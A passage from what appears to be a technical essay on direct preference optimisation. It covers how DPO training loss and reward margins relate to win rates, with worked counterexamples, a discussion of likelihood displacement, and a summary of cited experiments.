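H(p) is the entropy of the vote, which reflects how much raters disagree and is the same for every policy. The KL term measures the mismatch between the actual and implied vote splits and is zero only when q = p. Training can therefore lower this average only by bringing the implied splits closer to the actual ones.

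Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two splits agree on every pair when each margin equals the true difference in reward. The implicit reward then matches the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, so the policy maximises the KL-penalised reward objective. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) state as a proposition in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that DPO and two-stage reinforcement learning reach the same value of this objective, given unlimited data, exact optimisation and models that can represent the solution.

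The argument is stronger for online DPO, which trains on pairs sampled during the run. Shi, Song and colleagues show that, under a sampling scheme called PILAF, the gradient of the online DPO loss approximates the gradient of the value, apart from its sign and a step size that varies by prompt. Each update therefore moves the policy in roughly the right direction long before it reaches the optimum. The approximation can break down when rewards are large or the implicit reward is still a poor fit to the true one. Because the result concerns gradients, it supports minimizing the loss more than it supports comparing two loss values.

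### Where the assumptions fail

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all preferences follow from one scale. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give an example in which A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so A must beat C about 78% of the time. People's preferences need not be this consistent. The paper compares a Bradley-Terry reward model with a classifier that doesn't make this assumption. On OpenAssistant, a dataset whose raters ranked several answers together, the reward model predicted 82.8% of preferences and the classifier predicted 80.5%. On Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data (HH), which has no such common ranking, the reward model predicted 81.4% and the classifier predicted 85.2%.

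Unlimited data means a large number of pairs whose comparisons also link every answer the policy could write. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and the dataset only compares A with B and C with D. The loss then determines the odds within each pair, but a policy that gives A and B together 99% of the probability can have the same loss as one that gives 99% to C and D. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, rule this out by assuming that the best solution is finite and unique up to a constant for each prompt. Real datasets often have only two answers per prompt, out of an enormous number of possible ones.

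The number of votes per pair also affects how to interpret training loss. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss from a true reward between 0 and 1. On that scale no answer can win more than 73% of the votes, so the average loss over all votes can't go below 0.58. A run with one recorded vote per pair can still reach a training loss of 0.3, but only by fitting individual votes, so the fall below 0.58 doesn't indicate progress towards the target.

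Limited data can also hurt DPO more than reinforcement learning. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n samples, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a suitable reward model can reduce the error to about (k log d)/n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, d/n is about a hundred times (k log d)/n, ignoring constants.

Shi, Song and colleagues prove that when the policy model can't represent the ideal policy, reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model does at least as well as DPO, even with unlimited data. They also give an example where it does strictly better. In that example, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is not the best one the model can represent, and sampling fresh pairs with PILAF doesn't close the gap. DPO has the advantage when the reward model is the weak part, as may happen when a 6-billion-parameter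 reward model is used to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, the sizes OpenAI used for InstructGPT. When both models fall short, neither method is better in general.

The last assumption is exact optimisation, which no real run achieves. The loss changes little near its minimum, so two runs whose losses look almost identical on a chart can produce very different policies. For example, when three in four raters agree, a policy with a margin of 0.6 instead of the ideal 1.10 has an average loss only 0.025 above the minimum. But at a beta of 0.1, its log-ratio gap is 5 nats too small, so the odds between the two answers are wrong by a factor of about 150.

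The theory therefore implies only that, with the same data, reference model and beta, a policy with a lower loss on votes not used in training better predicts raters' preferences on pairs like those in the dataset. Experiments are needed to show whether it also writes better answers.

### Loss and win rate across 72 settings

The best evidence that a loss can track quality across objectives comes from an experiment by Zhang and Ranganath. They fine-tuned the open model Pythia-2.8B on the answers in OpenAssistant and HH to get a starting model for each dataset. They also trained a judge model for each dataset, relabelled the preference pairs with it and used the same judge to measure win rates, so they knew the "true" preferences.

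In each run, the policy and the starting model answered the same prompt, and a preference classifier estimated the chance that the policy's answer would win. PPO then tried to increase some function of that chance, less a KL penalty. Zhang and Ranganath varied three things:

- the function, which was the probability itself, its logarithm or its log-odds
- beta, which was 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1
- the classifier, which was the true judge, a less accurate judge or a Bradley-Terry reward model

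With two datasets, that makes 72 settings. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is the log-odds version with the reward model.

Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. In theory, the true judge and a low beta allow the highest win rates, but these settings often didn't produce them. On HH, the log-odds objective with the true judge and a beta of 0.001 won only 42% of the time, and replacing the judge with the imperfect reward model raised this to 70%. In a separate comparison on OpenAssistant, SFT on preferred answers did about as well as theory predicted while reinforcement learning fell well short, which also suggests a problem with optimisation.

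Only training loss was clearly associated with win rate. Runs with a lower loss tended to win more often (p = 0.00008 on Spearman's rank correlation test). The p-values were 0.968 for the choice of classifier and 0.133 for beta. The three comparisons between functions, which used a different test, had p-values of 0.54, 0.87 and 0.87.

A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a relationship, but it doesn't measure the relationship's strength. If each setting contributes one point, this p-value corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.45. The ranking by loss would then account for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking by win rate. That is enough to make loss the best predictor in the experiment, but a developer who used it to choose between two runs would often pick the worse one.

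The result is still surprising, because the losses were on different scales. The three functions turn the same chance of winning into quite different numbers:

| Chance that the policy's answer wins | Probability | Logarithm | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.85 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.85 |

The settings also differ in beta, which multiplies the KL penalty and ranges from 0.001 to 1. These differences should blur any relationship across settings, but the trend was still visible. This is probably because some runs optimised their objective much better than others, and that mattered more than which objective they used.

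However, the result doesn't extend to DPO. Every objective in the experiment rewarded the policy for beating the starting model with newly written answers, and the test measured how often it did so. Some correlation is therefore built in, because such an objective can improve only if the win rate (transformed by the chosen function) rises or the policy moves closer to the reference model. DPO's loss is computed from answers in a dataset and can improve without either change, as Zhang and Ranganath themselves prove. The experiment also used one small model, and the same judge supplied the training preferences and decided the wins. The trend might have been weaker with a different judge.

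### How researchers use loss and margin

The shared-optimum argument suggests keeping the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in the run) with the lowest held-out loss. Held-out loss avoids one weakness of training loss, because the model has had no chance to memorise the labels of the held-out pairs. This works only if held-out loss is lowest at about the same time as answer quality is highest. The pairs must also resemble what the policy now writes, which becomes less likely as training changes the policy.

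The case also applies only to the kind of quality that the preference labels capture. Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B by repeatedly sampling 32 answers per prompt and fine-tuning on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. A held-out preference loss on chat answers would not measure those abilities either, so a developer who cares about them has to test them separately.

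Tamine and colleagues selected checkpoints by the sign of the margin. They trained four models, the smallest with 135 million parameters, on nine sources of preference data for up to three epochs (passes over the data), mostly with IPO. For each source they set aside a quarter of the pairs available for training and computed

$$m=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

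They kept the checkpoint with the largest share of pairs for which m was above zero. They broke ties first by the greater improvement in preference accuracy over the reference model, then by the larger average margin.

Counting how many margins are positive keeps a few very large ones from dominating the result, but it treats a barely positive margin the same as a large one. Dividing by length can also change a margin's sign. Suppose that, relative to the reference model, a 20-token chosen answer loses 4 nats of log-probability and a 60-token rejected answer loses 6. The log-ratio gap is +2, so the pair counts as correct in a DPO log. Per token, the chosen answer lost 0.2 nats and the rejected one 0.1, so the pair counts as wrong when margins are divided by length.

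The rule suits Tamine and colleagues' purpose, which was to estimate how much each data source contributes to a model. Their method works with the probabilities of fixed answers, and the share of positive margins shows directly whether training has shifted those probabilities in the intended direction. A developer who used the same rule to pick a chat assistant would also have to assume that the checkpoint that sorts more of the given pairs correctly writes better answers of its own.

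Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, go further and treat a lower DPO training loss as better performance of DPO itself. They were testing a new way to label pairs. A language model describes what an answer lacks, and the answer's score is the similarity between that description and the answer. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with online DPO under four labelling schemes and compared 1,000 answers from each resulting model with the original model's:

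| Source of labels | Fall in training loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0011 | 49.9% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 0.0020 | 50.1% |
| New method, judge changes with the policy | 0.0033 | 51.3% |
| New method, fixed judge | 0.0059 | 52.0% |

The two rankings agree perfectly, but the win rates are too close together for this to be strong evidence that the loss indicates quality. With 1,000 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and Stranges and Yang report that the differences were not statistically significant. The falls in loss are also tiny. Near the starting value of 0.693, the loss falls by about half the average margin, so even the largest fall implies a margin of only about 0.012. At their beta of 0.1, that changes the odds between two typical answers by about an eighth.

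The runs also had different labels, so their losses measure success at different tasks. Under the 1-to-10 ratings, 42.78% of pairs were tied, compared with 2% under the new method, and a model can't learn to predict the winner of a tie. Fewer ties make the labels easier to learn, even if the labels are no better. For example, labels that always preferred the longer answer would be very easy to learn and might produce the largest fall in loss. To compare labelling schemes by loss, a developer would have to evaluate every model on the same set of trusted labels.

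Repeated runs would help too. Tamine and colleagues trained the same sequence of sources with three random seeds and compared other differences against the average disagreement between those runs. Stranges and Yang caution that other seeds could have changed the trends in their reward curves.

### Finding faults in a run

People can agree that a bad training curve is a reason to investigate even if they disagree about whether a good one means good answers. Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify, yet they use training loss to explain why some of their runs did badly. For DPO, likely causes of several common problems in the curves can be inferred from the formulas.

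Reward accuracy stuck at one half means the model is doing no better than guessing. The labels may be random, contradictory or full of ties, or the learning rate may be too low. If 43% of pairs are ties with an arbitrary winner, even a model that gets all the rest right will reach only about 79%. The first few readings are uninformative, because on the first step no chosen answer scores above its rejected one yet and the log can show 0% accuracy. Small batches are also noisy, and with 64 pairs a model that guesses will often score 56% or 44%. If training accuracy later climbs while held-out accuracy stays at one half, the model is memorising labels that it can't generalise from.

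Margins that never leave zero usually point to a fault in the software or its settings. The policy's own log-probabilities help to locate the fault. If they change while every margin stays at exactly zero, the reference model is probably changing along with the policy, perhaps because the two share weights. If they don't change either, the optimiser may not be updating the weights, or the software may be cutting off long answers before the point where the chosen and rejected texts differ. The two answers are then identical, and their gradients cancel. An *average* margin near zero is weaker evidence of a fault, because large positive and negative margins can cancel out. Looking at individual pairs shows whether this has happened.

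Sudden spikes in the loss may come from a learning rate that is too high, a numerical error or a few bad examples. Even one pair can cause a spike. A margin of −20 gives a loss of 20, and if the other 63 pairs in the batch each have a loss of 0.3, the average doubles to 0.61. If the loss recovers at the next step, the batch is the first thing to check. If it stays high, the update has probably damaged the policy, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint is safer.

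Accuracy that reaches 100% within a few steps is usually a sign of a problem. When three in four raters agree on each pair and the dataset records one rater's vote, no model can predict much more than 75% of votes it hasn't seen. A perfect score on new pairs suggests that something other than quality distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. The rejected answers may be cut short, the chosen ones may all come from a model with a recognisable style, or a formatting mark may appear on one side only. A developer can check by predicting the chosen answer with a simple rule, such as picking the longer answer or the one with the mark. If the rule is right for nearly all the pairs, the policy may have learned only that rule.

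## The case for judging only what the model generates

Zhang and Ranganath's main claim is that preference data alone can justify only one kind of score for a language model, a win rate on the model's own answers. On this view, a loss on fixed pairs can't establish that one model is better than another, even though training loss was the best predictor of win rate in the 72 settings they compared. Their argument is mathematical, so small examples are enough to check what it proves.

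### Two requirements and one kind of score

Zhang and Ranganath begin with how preference data arise. A prompt comes from a distribution of prompts, two answers come from a distribution of answers, and a rater picks one. The data therefore contain information about both which answers people prefer and how often each prompt and answer appears. An evaluation based only on these data should account for both.

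Respecting preferences means that a model gets more credit for an answer if more raters would pick that answer over the competitor's. The credit for a single comparison must therefore be an increasing function of the share of raters who pick the model's answer. Respecting frequencies means that each comparison counts as often as it would occur if the model and the competitor both answered the prompts. An answer that the model writes half the time gets half the weight, and one that it never writes gets none. Only one formula does both:

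$$W_h(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[h\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here q is the competitor, p is the share of raters who prefer y to y′, and h is any increasing function. If h leaves p unchanged, W is the ordinary win rate. Zhang and Ranganath prove that no other evaluation meets both requirements.

DPO loss reflects raters' preferences fairly well, since it falls when the policy shifts towards the answer they chose. It doesn't reflect how often the policy would generate each answer, because the dataset sets the weights, and a pair counts the same whether the policy writes those two answers constantly or would never write either. Reward accuracy has the same defect, as does any other average over fixed pairs, including held-out ones.

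### A falling loss with a falling win rate

A variant of an example by Zhang and Ranganath shows how much this can matter. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. Everyone prefers A to B, and everyone prefers both to C. The dataset contains a single pair, with A chosen and B rejected. Training with a beta of 1 changes the model's probabilities as follows:

| Answer | Before | After | Log-ratio | Win rate of this answer against the starting model |
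|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.69 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.78 | +1.36 | 0.1 |

The last column counts a tie as half a win. Answer A ties with another A 40% of the time, which adds 0.2, and beats B or C the other 60%, which adds 0.6, for a total of 0.8.

The margin on the pair is −0.69 − (−3.00) = 2.30, the natural log of 10, so the loss falls from 0.693 to

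$$-\log\sigma(\log 10)=\log\big(1+\tfrac{1}{10}\big)=0.095$$

The win rate against the starting model is the average of the last column, weighted by the model's probabilities:

$$\text{before: } 0.4\times0.8+0.4\times0.4+0.2\times0.1=0.50$$
$$\text{after: } 0.2\times0.8+0.02\times0.4+0.78\times0.1=0.246$$

The loss fell by 86%, but the win rate halved. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are both 100%, yet the model now gives the worst answer 78% of the time. The chosen answer also became less likely, as happens in real DPO runs.

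The loss doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the odds of A against B, which rose tenfold. Any policy with ten-to-one odds has a loss of 0.095, whether it never writes C and wins 76% of the time or almost always writes C and wins about 10%. A smaller beta doesn't help, because the loss still falls, to 0.58, when beta is 0.1.

The cause is poor coverage, since the dataset has no pair that includes C. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use a standard way to measure how well the data cover a given policy. For one prompt, their coefficient is

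$$\sum_{y}\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

where π_data is the distribution that the dataset's answers came from. If the dataset draws A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time, the coefficient is about 2 for a policy that always writes A and 100 for one that always writes C. Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coefficient among all policies, here 100, even though nobody wants the policy that produces it. With C missing from the data altogether, the coefficient is infinite and there is no guarantee.

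Full coverage wouldn't be enough either. Suppose the dataset has all three pairs in equal numbers, and the model starts with A at 0.02 and B and C at 0.49 each. Training moves it to A 0.10, B 0.30 and C 0.60. At a beta of 1, the losses are 0.12 on the pair A, B, 0.22 on A, C and 1.10 on B, C. The average is 0.48, well below 0.693, but the win rate against the starting model drops from 0.50 to 0.47. The two pairs that improved make up two-thirds of the dataset, but both include A, which the model still writes only a tenth of the time. The rest of its answers are B or C, and training shifted those toward C, the worse of the two.

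### Correspondence and consistency

Zhang and Ranganath name two possible properties of training objectives. An objective has win-rate correspondence if a better value always means a better win rate. It has win-rate consistency if the policy with the best possible value also has the best win rate. Someone reading a training curve halfway through a run needs correspondence, because consistency describes only the end point of perfect training.

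Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty has both properties for the form of win rate it maximises. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of one output beating another equal the difference between their rewards. The policy's average reward is therefore its log-odds win rate plus the competitor's average reward, which is constant.

Even with a perfect reward model, though, average reward can rise while the ordinary win rate falls, because reward measures the log-odds of winning. A model that wins 60% of the votes on every prompt has average log-odds of 0.41. A model that wins 99% on half the prompts and 15% on the rest has higher average log-odds, 1.43, but a win rate of only 57%.

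A KL penalty weakens both properties. In the first three-answer example, a model that always writes A has a win rate of 0.8. With a beta of 1, the penalty is log(1/0.4) = 0.92, so the objective is −0.12. Returning to the reference model's probabilities would raise the objective to 0.50 but lower the win rate to 0.50. Correspondence holds only for the win rate minus the penalty, and the optimum has the best win rate only among policies no further from the reference model than it is.

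DPO lacks correspondence, as the examples show. It is consistent only under ideal conditions, where it shares its optimum with KL-penalised reinforcement learning. DPO's loss must include the reference model, but as beta approaches zero, the shared optimum puts all the probability on the best answer. The original derivation also assumes that training can set the probability of each answer separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) questions whether the equivalence holds in real networks, where all answers share the same weights, and proposes a modified algorithm, AuxDPO, to restore it.

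SFT on chosen answers has neither property. In the first example, raising A's probability from 0.40 to 0.41 while setting B's to 0 and C's to 0.59 lowers the SFT loss from 0.916 to 0.892, but it also lowers the win rate from 0.50 to 0.39. Perfect SFT only reproduces the distribution of chosen answers. If both answers in every pair come from the starting model, that distribution is A 0.64, B 0.32 and C 0.04, because B is chosen whenever it is paired with C or another B. This gives a win rate of 0.64, compared with 0.80 for always writing A.

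There is also a general ceiling. Let w(y) be the chance that an answer beats a random one from the starting model. A model that perfectly imitates the chosen answers then has a win rate of

$$\tfrac12+2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(w(y)\big)$$

against the starting model, which can't exceed two-thirds. Unpenalised reinforcement learning has no such ceiling.

| Objective | Correspondence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
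| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | for win rate minus penalty | best win rate within its KL divergence |
| DPO | no | as in the row above, under ideal conditions |
| DPO, beta approaching zero | no | yes, under ideal conditions |
| SFT on chosen answers, with or without a KL penalty | no | no |

### Pairs sampled from the current model

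If fixed answers give the wrong weights, a natural remedy is to sample answers from the current model and have raters label those. This would have exposed the decline in both examples. In the first, if we drew pairs of different answers from the starting model, half would be A and B, a quarter A and C, and a quarter B and C. After training, the losses on the last two pairs are 2.17 and 4.37, so the average loss rises from 0.69 to 1.68. In the example with full coverage, nearly all newly sampled pairs would be B and C, and the loss would rise to 1.03.

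Careful sampling brings DPO closer still to reinforcement learning. *PILAF* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sampling scheme that makes the DPO gradient approximate that of the penalised reward. Sometimes both answers in a pair come from the policy. At other times, one comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference model and the other from a version pulled back towards it. Raters thus compare answers along the direction in which the policy has been moving.

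The remaining error can be large. In the result by Shi, Song and colleagues, it is a sum of squared errors in the implicit reward gaps, each multiplied by a factor no larger than

$$\frac{\delta}{6\sqrt{3}\;\sigma'(R_{\max}+\delta)}$$

where R_max is the largest true reward, δ is the largest error in a gap and σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. With R_max at 1 and δ at 0.1, the limit is 0.05. With R_max at 5 and δ at 1, it is 39, which guarantees almost nothing. Fresh pairs don't make up for a weak policy model either, but when the reward model and the policy model have matching limitations, online DPO can outperform both ordinary DPO and reinforcement learning.

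Even with fresh pairs, the loss is a poor score for comparing models, because each model is scored on different pairs. In the example, a model that always writes A has the highest possible win rate. But the two answers in each of its fresh pairs are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693, the same as an untrained model's.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that IPO has the same optimum as a KL-penalised win rate against whatever distribution supplied the pairs. IPO is therefore consistent in the penalised sense without the Bradley-Terry assumption, but changing the source of the pairs changes the competitor and therefore the target.

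Chen, He and colleagues then study repeated rounds, in which each new policy helps supply the answers for the next. When most answers come from the current policy and the updates are large, the policy can oscillate if preferences form a cycle, or collapse onto a few answers if preferences are strongly ordered. They also derive settings that guarantee convergence. Cycles can make win rate misleading too. If preferences work like rock-paper-scissors, a model could beat its predecessor in three successive rounds and end up where it began.

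### Possible failures and common ones

The counterexamples prove that loss and quality can diverge, but they don't show how often this happens, and loss could still track win rate in nearly every run. They rely on changing three probabilities arbitrarily. In a real network, an update that makes B less likely may well make similar bad answers less likely too, including ones absent from the dataset.

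Experiments show that training metrics and output quality do diverge in ordinary training. Barla and colleagues trained several open models with DPO and measured their win rates against the initial models on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark. For every base model, the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) found that the final validation loss correlated poorly with benchmark scores.

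Barla and colleagues also tested a remedy based on the coverage explanation. Their method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data and gives an answer high probability only if all of them do. The practical version applies this rule token by token. With a large enough ensemble (three policies for Llama, two for the 7-billion-parameter models), its win rates rose and then levelled off. This fits the idea that DPO goes wrong on answers the data barely cover, but doesn't prove it, because combining several models could help for other reasons and each member trains on less data than a single DPO model would.

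The theorem is also limited because it concerns "preference data alone". Developers usually know more than which of two answers people picked. They may have the correct answer to a maths problem, tests for a program or rules about dangerous requests, and people can prefer confident answers that fail all of these checks. Developers may also care about skills that the prompts don't test. Chen, Malladi and colleagues mention a common alternative benchmark, which plots reward against divergence from the initial model as a rough check that the model has learned the preferences without losing earlier knowledge. The theorem shows only that preference data can't justify such measures, not that they are illegitimate.

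The theorem also doesn't specify the competitor, and valid win rates against different competitors can rank the same two answers differently. In the four-answer simulation by Azar and colleagues, IPO settled on the fourth answer and DPO on the first. Against a competitor that writes all four equally often, the fourth answer wins 69% of the time and the first 50%. Against a competitor that writes the second answer 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the first wins 79% and the fourth 73%.

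The formula also uses the true share of raters who prefer an answer, while a measured win rate relies on a judge. The judge in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments was 68.8% accurate, and they evaluated on 100 prompts. Raters disagree with one another, so even an ideal judge would score below 100%. If such a judge made its mistakes at random, a true win rate of 60% would appear as about 54% and the ranking of models would not change, but if its mistakes favoured some trait of the answers, such as length, the ranking could reverse. Comparing several chat benchmarks doesn't rule out this bias because, as *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* points out, their agreement does not establish that they measure true quality.

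### The reply for loss

A developer can accept the theorem and still use loss for narrow purposes. A win rate on 100 prompts, with one win or loss each, has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too coarse to separate neighbouring checkpoints. The developer can average held-out loss over thousands of pairs with little compute. Zhang and Ranganath themselves chose their SFT and DPO checkpoints by validation loss. Barla and colleagues reject that practice for DPO because stopping at the best evaluation loss gave them a suboptimal checkpoint.

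The shared optimum gives this reply some theoretical support, though the support weakens as the model moves away from its starting point.

In the three-answer example, the failed model's KL divergence from the starting model had reached 0.86 nats, close to the 0.92 of a model that writes only A. A developer couldn't have told these two models apart by divergence alone, but would have found about eight Cs, on average, in ten answers from the failed model.

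## Whether a wider margin means good answers became more likely

During DPO training, the margin can widen and the preference loss can improve while the chosen answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answers lose probability faster. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It happened in the three-answer counterexample and happens in many real runs.

A model's probabilities add up to one, so when both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it. Whether this displacement does harm depends on which answers gain.

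### How one update can lower both answers

Write g_w for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, which is the direction in which to change the weights to make that answer more likely, and g_l for the rejected answer's. A DPO update moves the weights along g_w − g_l. For a small step on one pair, and leaving out a positive factor common to both lines, the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;\propto\;\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$
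$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\;\propto\;g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so a small enough step can't narrow the pair's own gap. But the chosen answer can still become less likely if the overlap g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². The overlap is large when the two answers share words, facts or style, because the same weights then produce both. If ‖g_w‖² is 4, ‖g_l‖² is 9 and the overlap is 5, the chosen answer changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, so the gap grows by 3 even though both answers become less likely.

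Overlap is usually positive on ordinary data. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured it for a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B and found it was above zero for 71.4% of pairs in the test set of UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which different models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the better answer. In one of the paper's examples, both answers report that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one only adds that Dan is the protagonist. The chosen answer becomes less likely only if the overlap exceeds ‖g_w‖², which is more likely to happen when the rejected answer has the larger gradient.

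### Where the lost probability goes

At each position, a language model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector, then scores every possible next token by taking the dot product of that vector and the token's own vector. We can therefore work out by hand which tokens training makes more likely.

Suppose training is meant to make a model answer "No" rather than "Never", and each token has a vector of two numbers, the first for how far it expresses agreement and the second for how plain it is. No is (−1, 1), Never is (−2, −1) and Yes is (1, 1). The DPO gradient moves the hidden vector in the direction of No minus Never, which is (1, 2). Adding (1, 2) to the hidden vector raises the score of No by 1 and lowers the score of Never by 4. It also raises the score of Yes by 3, because Yes, like No, is less negative and plainer than Never.

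| | Before | After 0.3 units | After 1.5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of No | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Probability of Never | 0.15 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |
| Probability of Yes | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| DPO loss at a beta of 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

At first, the probability of "Never" falls by more than the probability of "Yes" rises, so "No" also becomes more likely. Once "Never" has almost no probability left, any further increase in "Yes" makes "No" less likely. The loss falls throughout, and the model ends up agreeing with a statement that both answers in the pair rejected.

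In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured how a language model's answers changed early in training. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen answer and an answer similar in meaning became more likely, the rejected answer became less likely, and unrelated answers hardly changed. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the chosen answers became less likely. The researchers attribute this partly to similarity between answers in different pairs, because an update that suits one pair also changes the probabilities of answers in others.

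A further effect appears once the rejected answer is already very unlikely. Pushing down a token's log-probability raises the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model's favourites gain the most. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured this "squeezing" in Pythia-410M, a small open model, after DPO on Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data. The log-probability of the model's own top choices rose by 5.85, while the chosen answers lost 11.90 and the rejected ones 26.35. They also tracked unrelated answers under several methods:

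| Method | Change in gap | Change in chosen answers | Change in unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Cal-DPO adds a term that ties the implicit reward to a fixed target, and Gate-DPO is Mouiche and Bahi's own method. Gate-DPO and IPO widened the gap by exactly the same amount, but the chosen answers became more likely under Gate-DPO and less likely under IPO. Plain DPO had by far the widest gap of the four and the largest declines on every other measure. The model was tiny and trained for five or six epochs, which is long for DPO, so the sizes of these changes are a poor guide to a typical run, though the mismatch between gap and likelihood is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

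### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, or the SFT phase. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested DPO in a setting that removed most of these factors. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, assigned a preferred and a dispreferred one-token answer, and trained on a single randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

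| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no"; "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
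| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Variants here are the same word with different capitalization or a leading space, which the model treats as separate tokens. When only these variants gain probability, a reader would notice almost no difference in the answers, even though Llama-3-8B had nearly stopped producing the exact token it was trained to prefer. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The catastrophic cases came from pairs with similar meanings, such as No and Never.

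The results were similar with IPO instead of DPO, and with base models that had no SFT. So displacement requires neither SFT nor a large dataset, although more training pairs can make it worse.

### Which pairs cause it

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the model's hidden vectors. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions of the chosen answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

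$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient formula above, but with the sign reversed and hidden vectors in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the chosen answer will become less likely. The derivation assumes that training can set the hidden vectors freely. It also replaces a set of coefficients with ones, though in practice the coefficients were mostly positive.

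To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, including the lowest and highest ends. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B separately on each group. In all three models, ranking the groups by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The chosen answers became more likely in the low-scoring groups and much less likely in the high-scoring ones. Neither the number of edits separating the two texts, a measure earlier work had suggested, nor the similarity of their final hidden vectors predicted displacement.

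CHES partly measures length. Over 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors in Llama-3-8B were positive on this data, so each extra token in the rejected answer tends to raise the score. In the extreme case where all hidden vectors are the same unit vector, a pair with a 20-token chosen answer and a 40-token rejected one scores 800 − 400 = 400, while the reverse scores 800 − 1,600 = −800. In practice, the rejected answer was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. Filtering out pairs with high raw CHES scores would therefore favour pairs whose chosen answer is longer, and might teach the model to write needlessly long answers, so Razin and colleagues filtered with a length-normalised version.

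### Safety training that lowered refusal rates

They applied that filter to a case where displacement did obvious damage. They wanted Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model identified which answers were refusals. Refusals ranked above other answers, and a reward model broke ties. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

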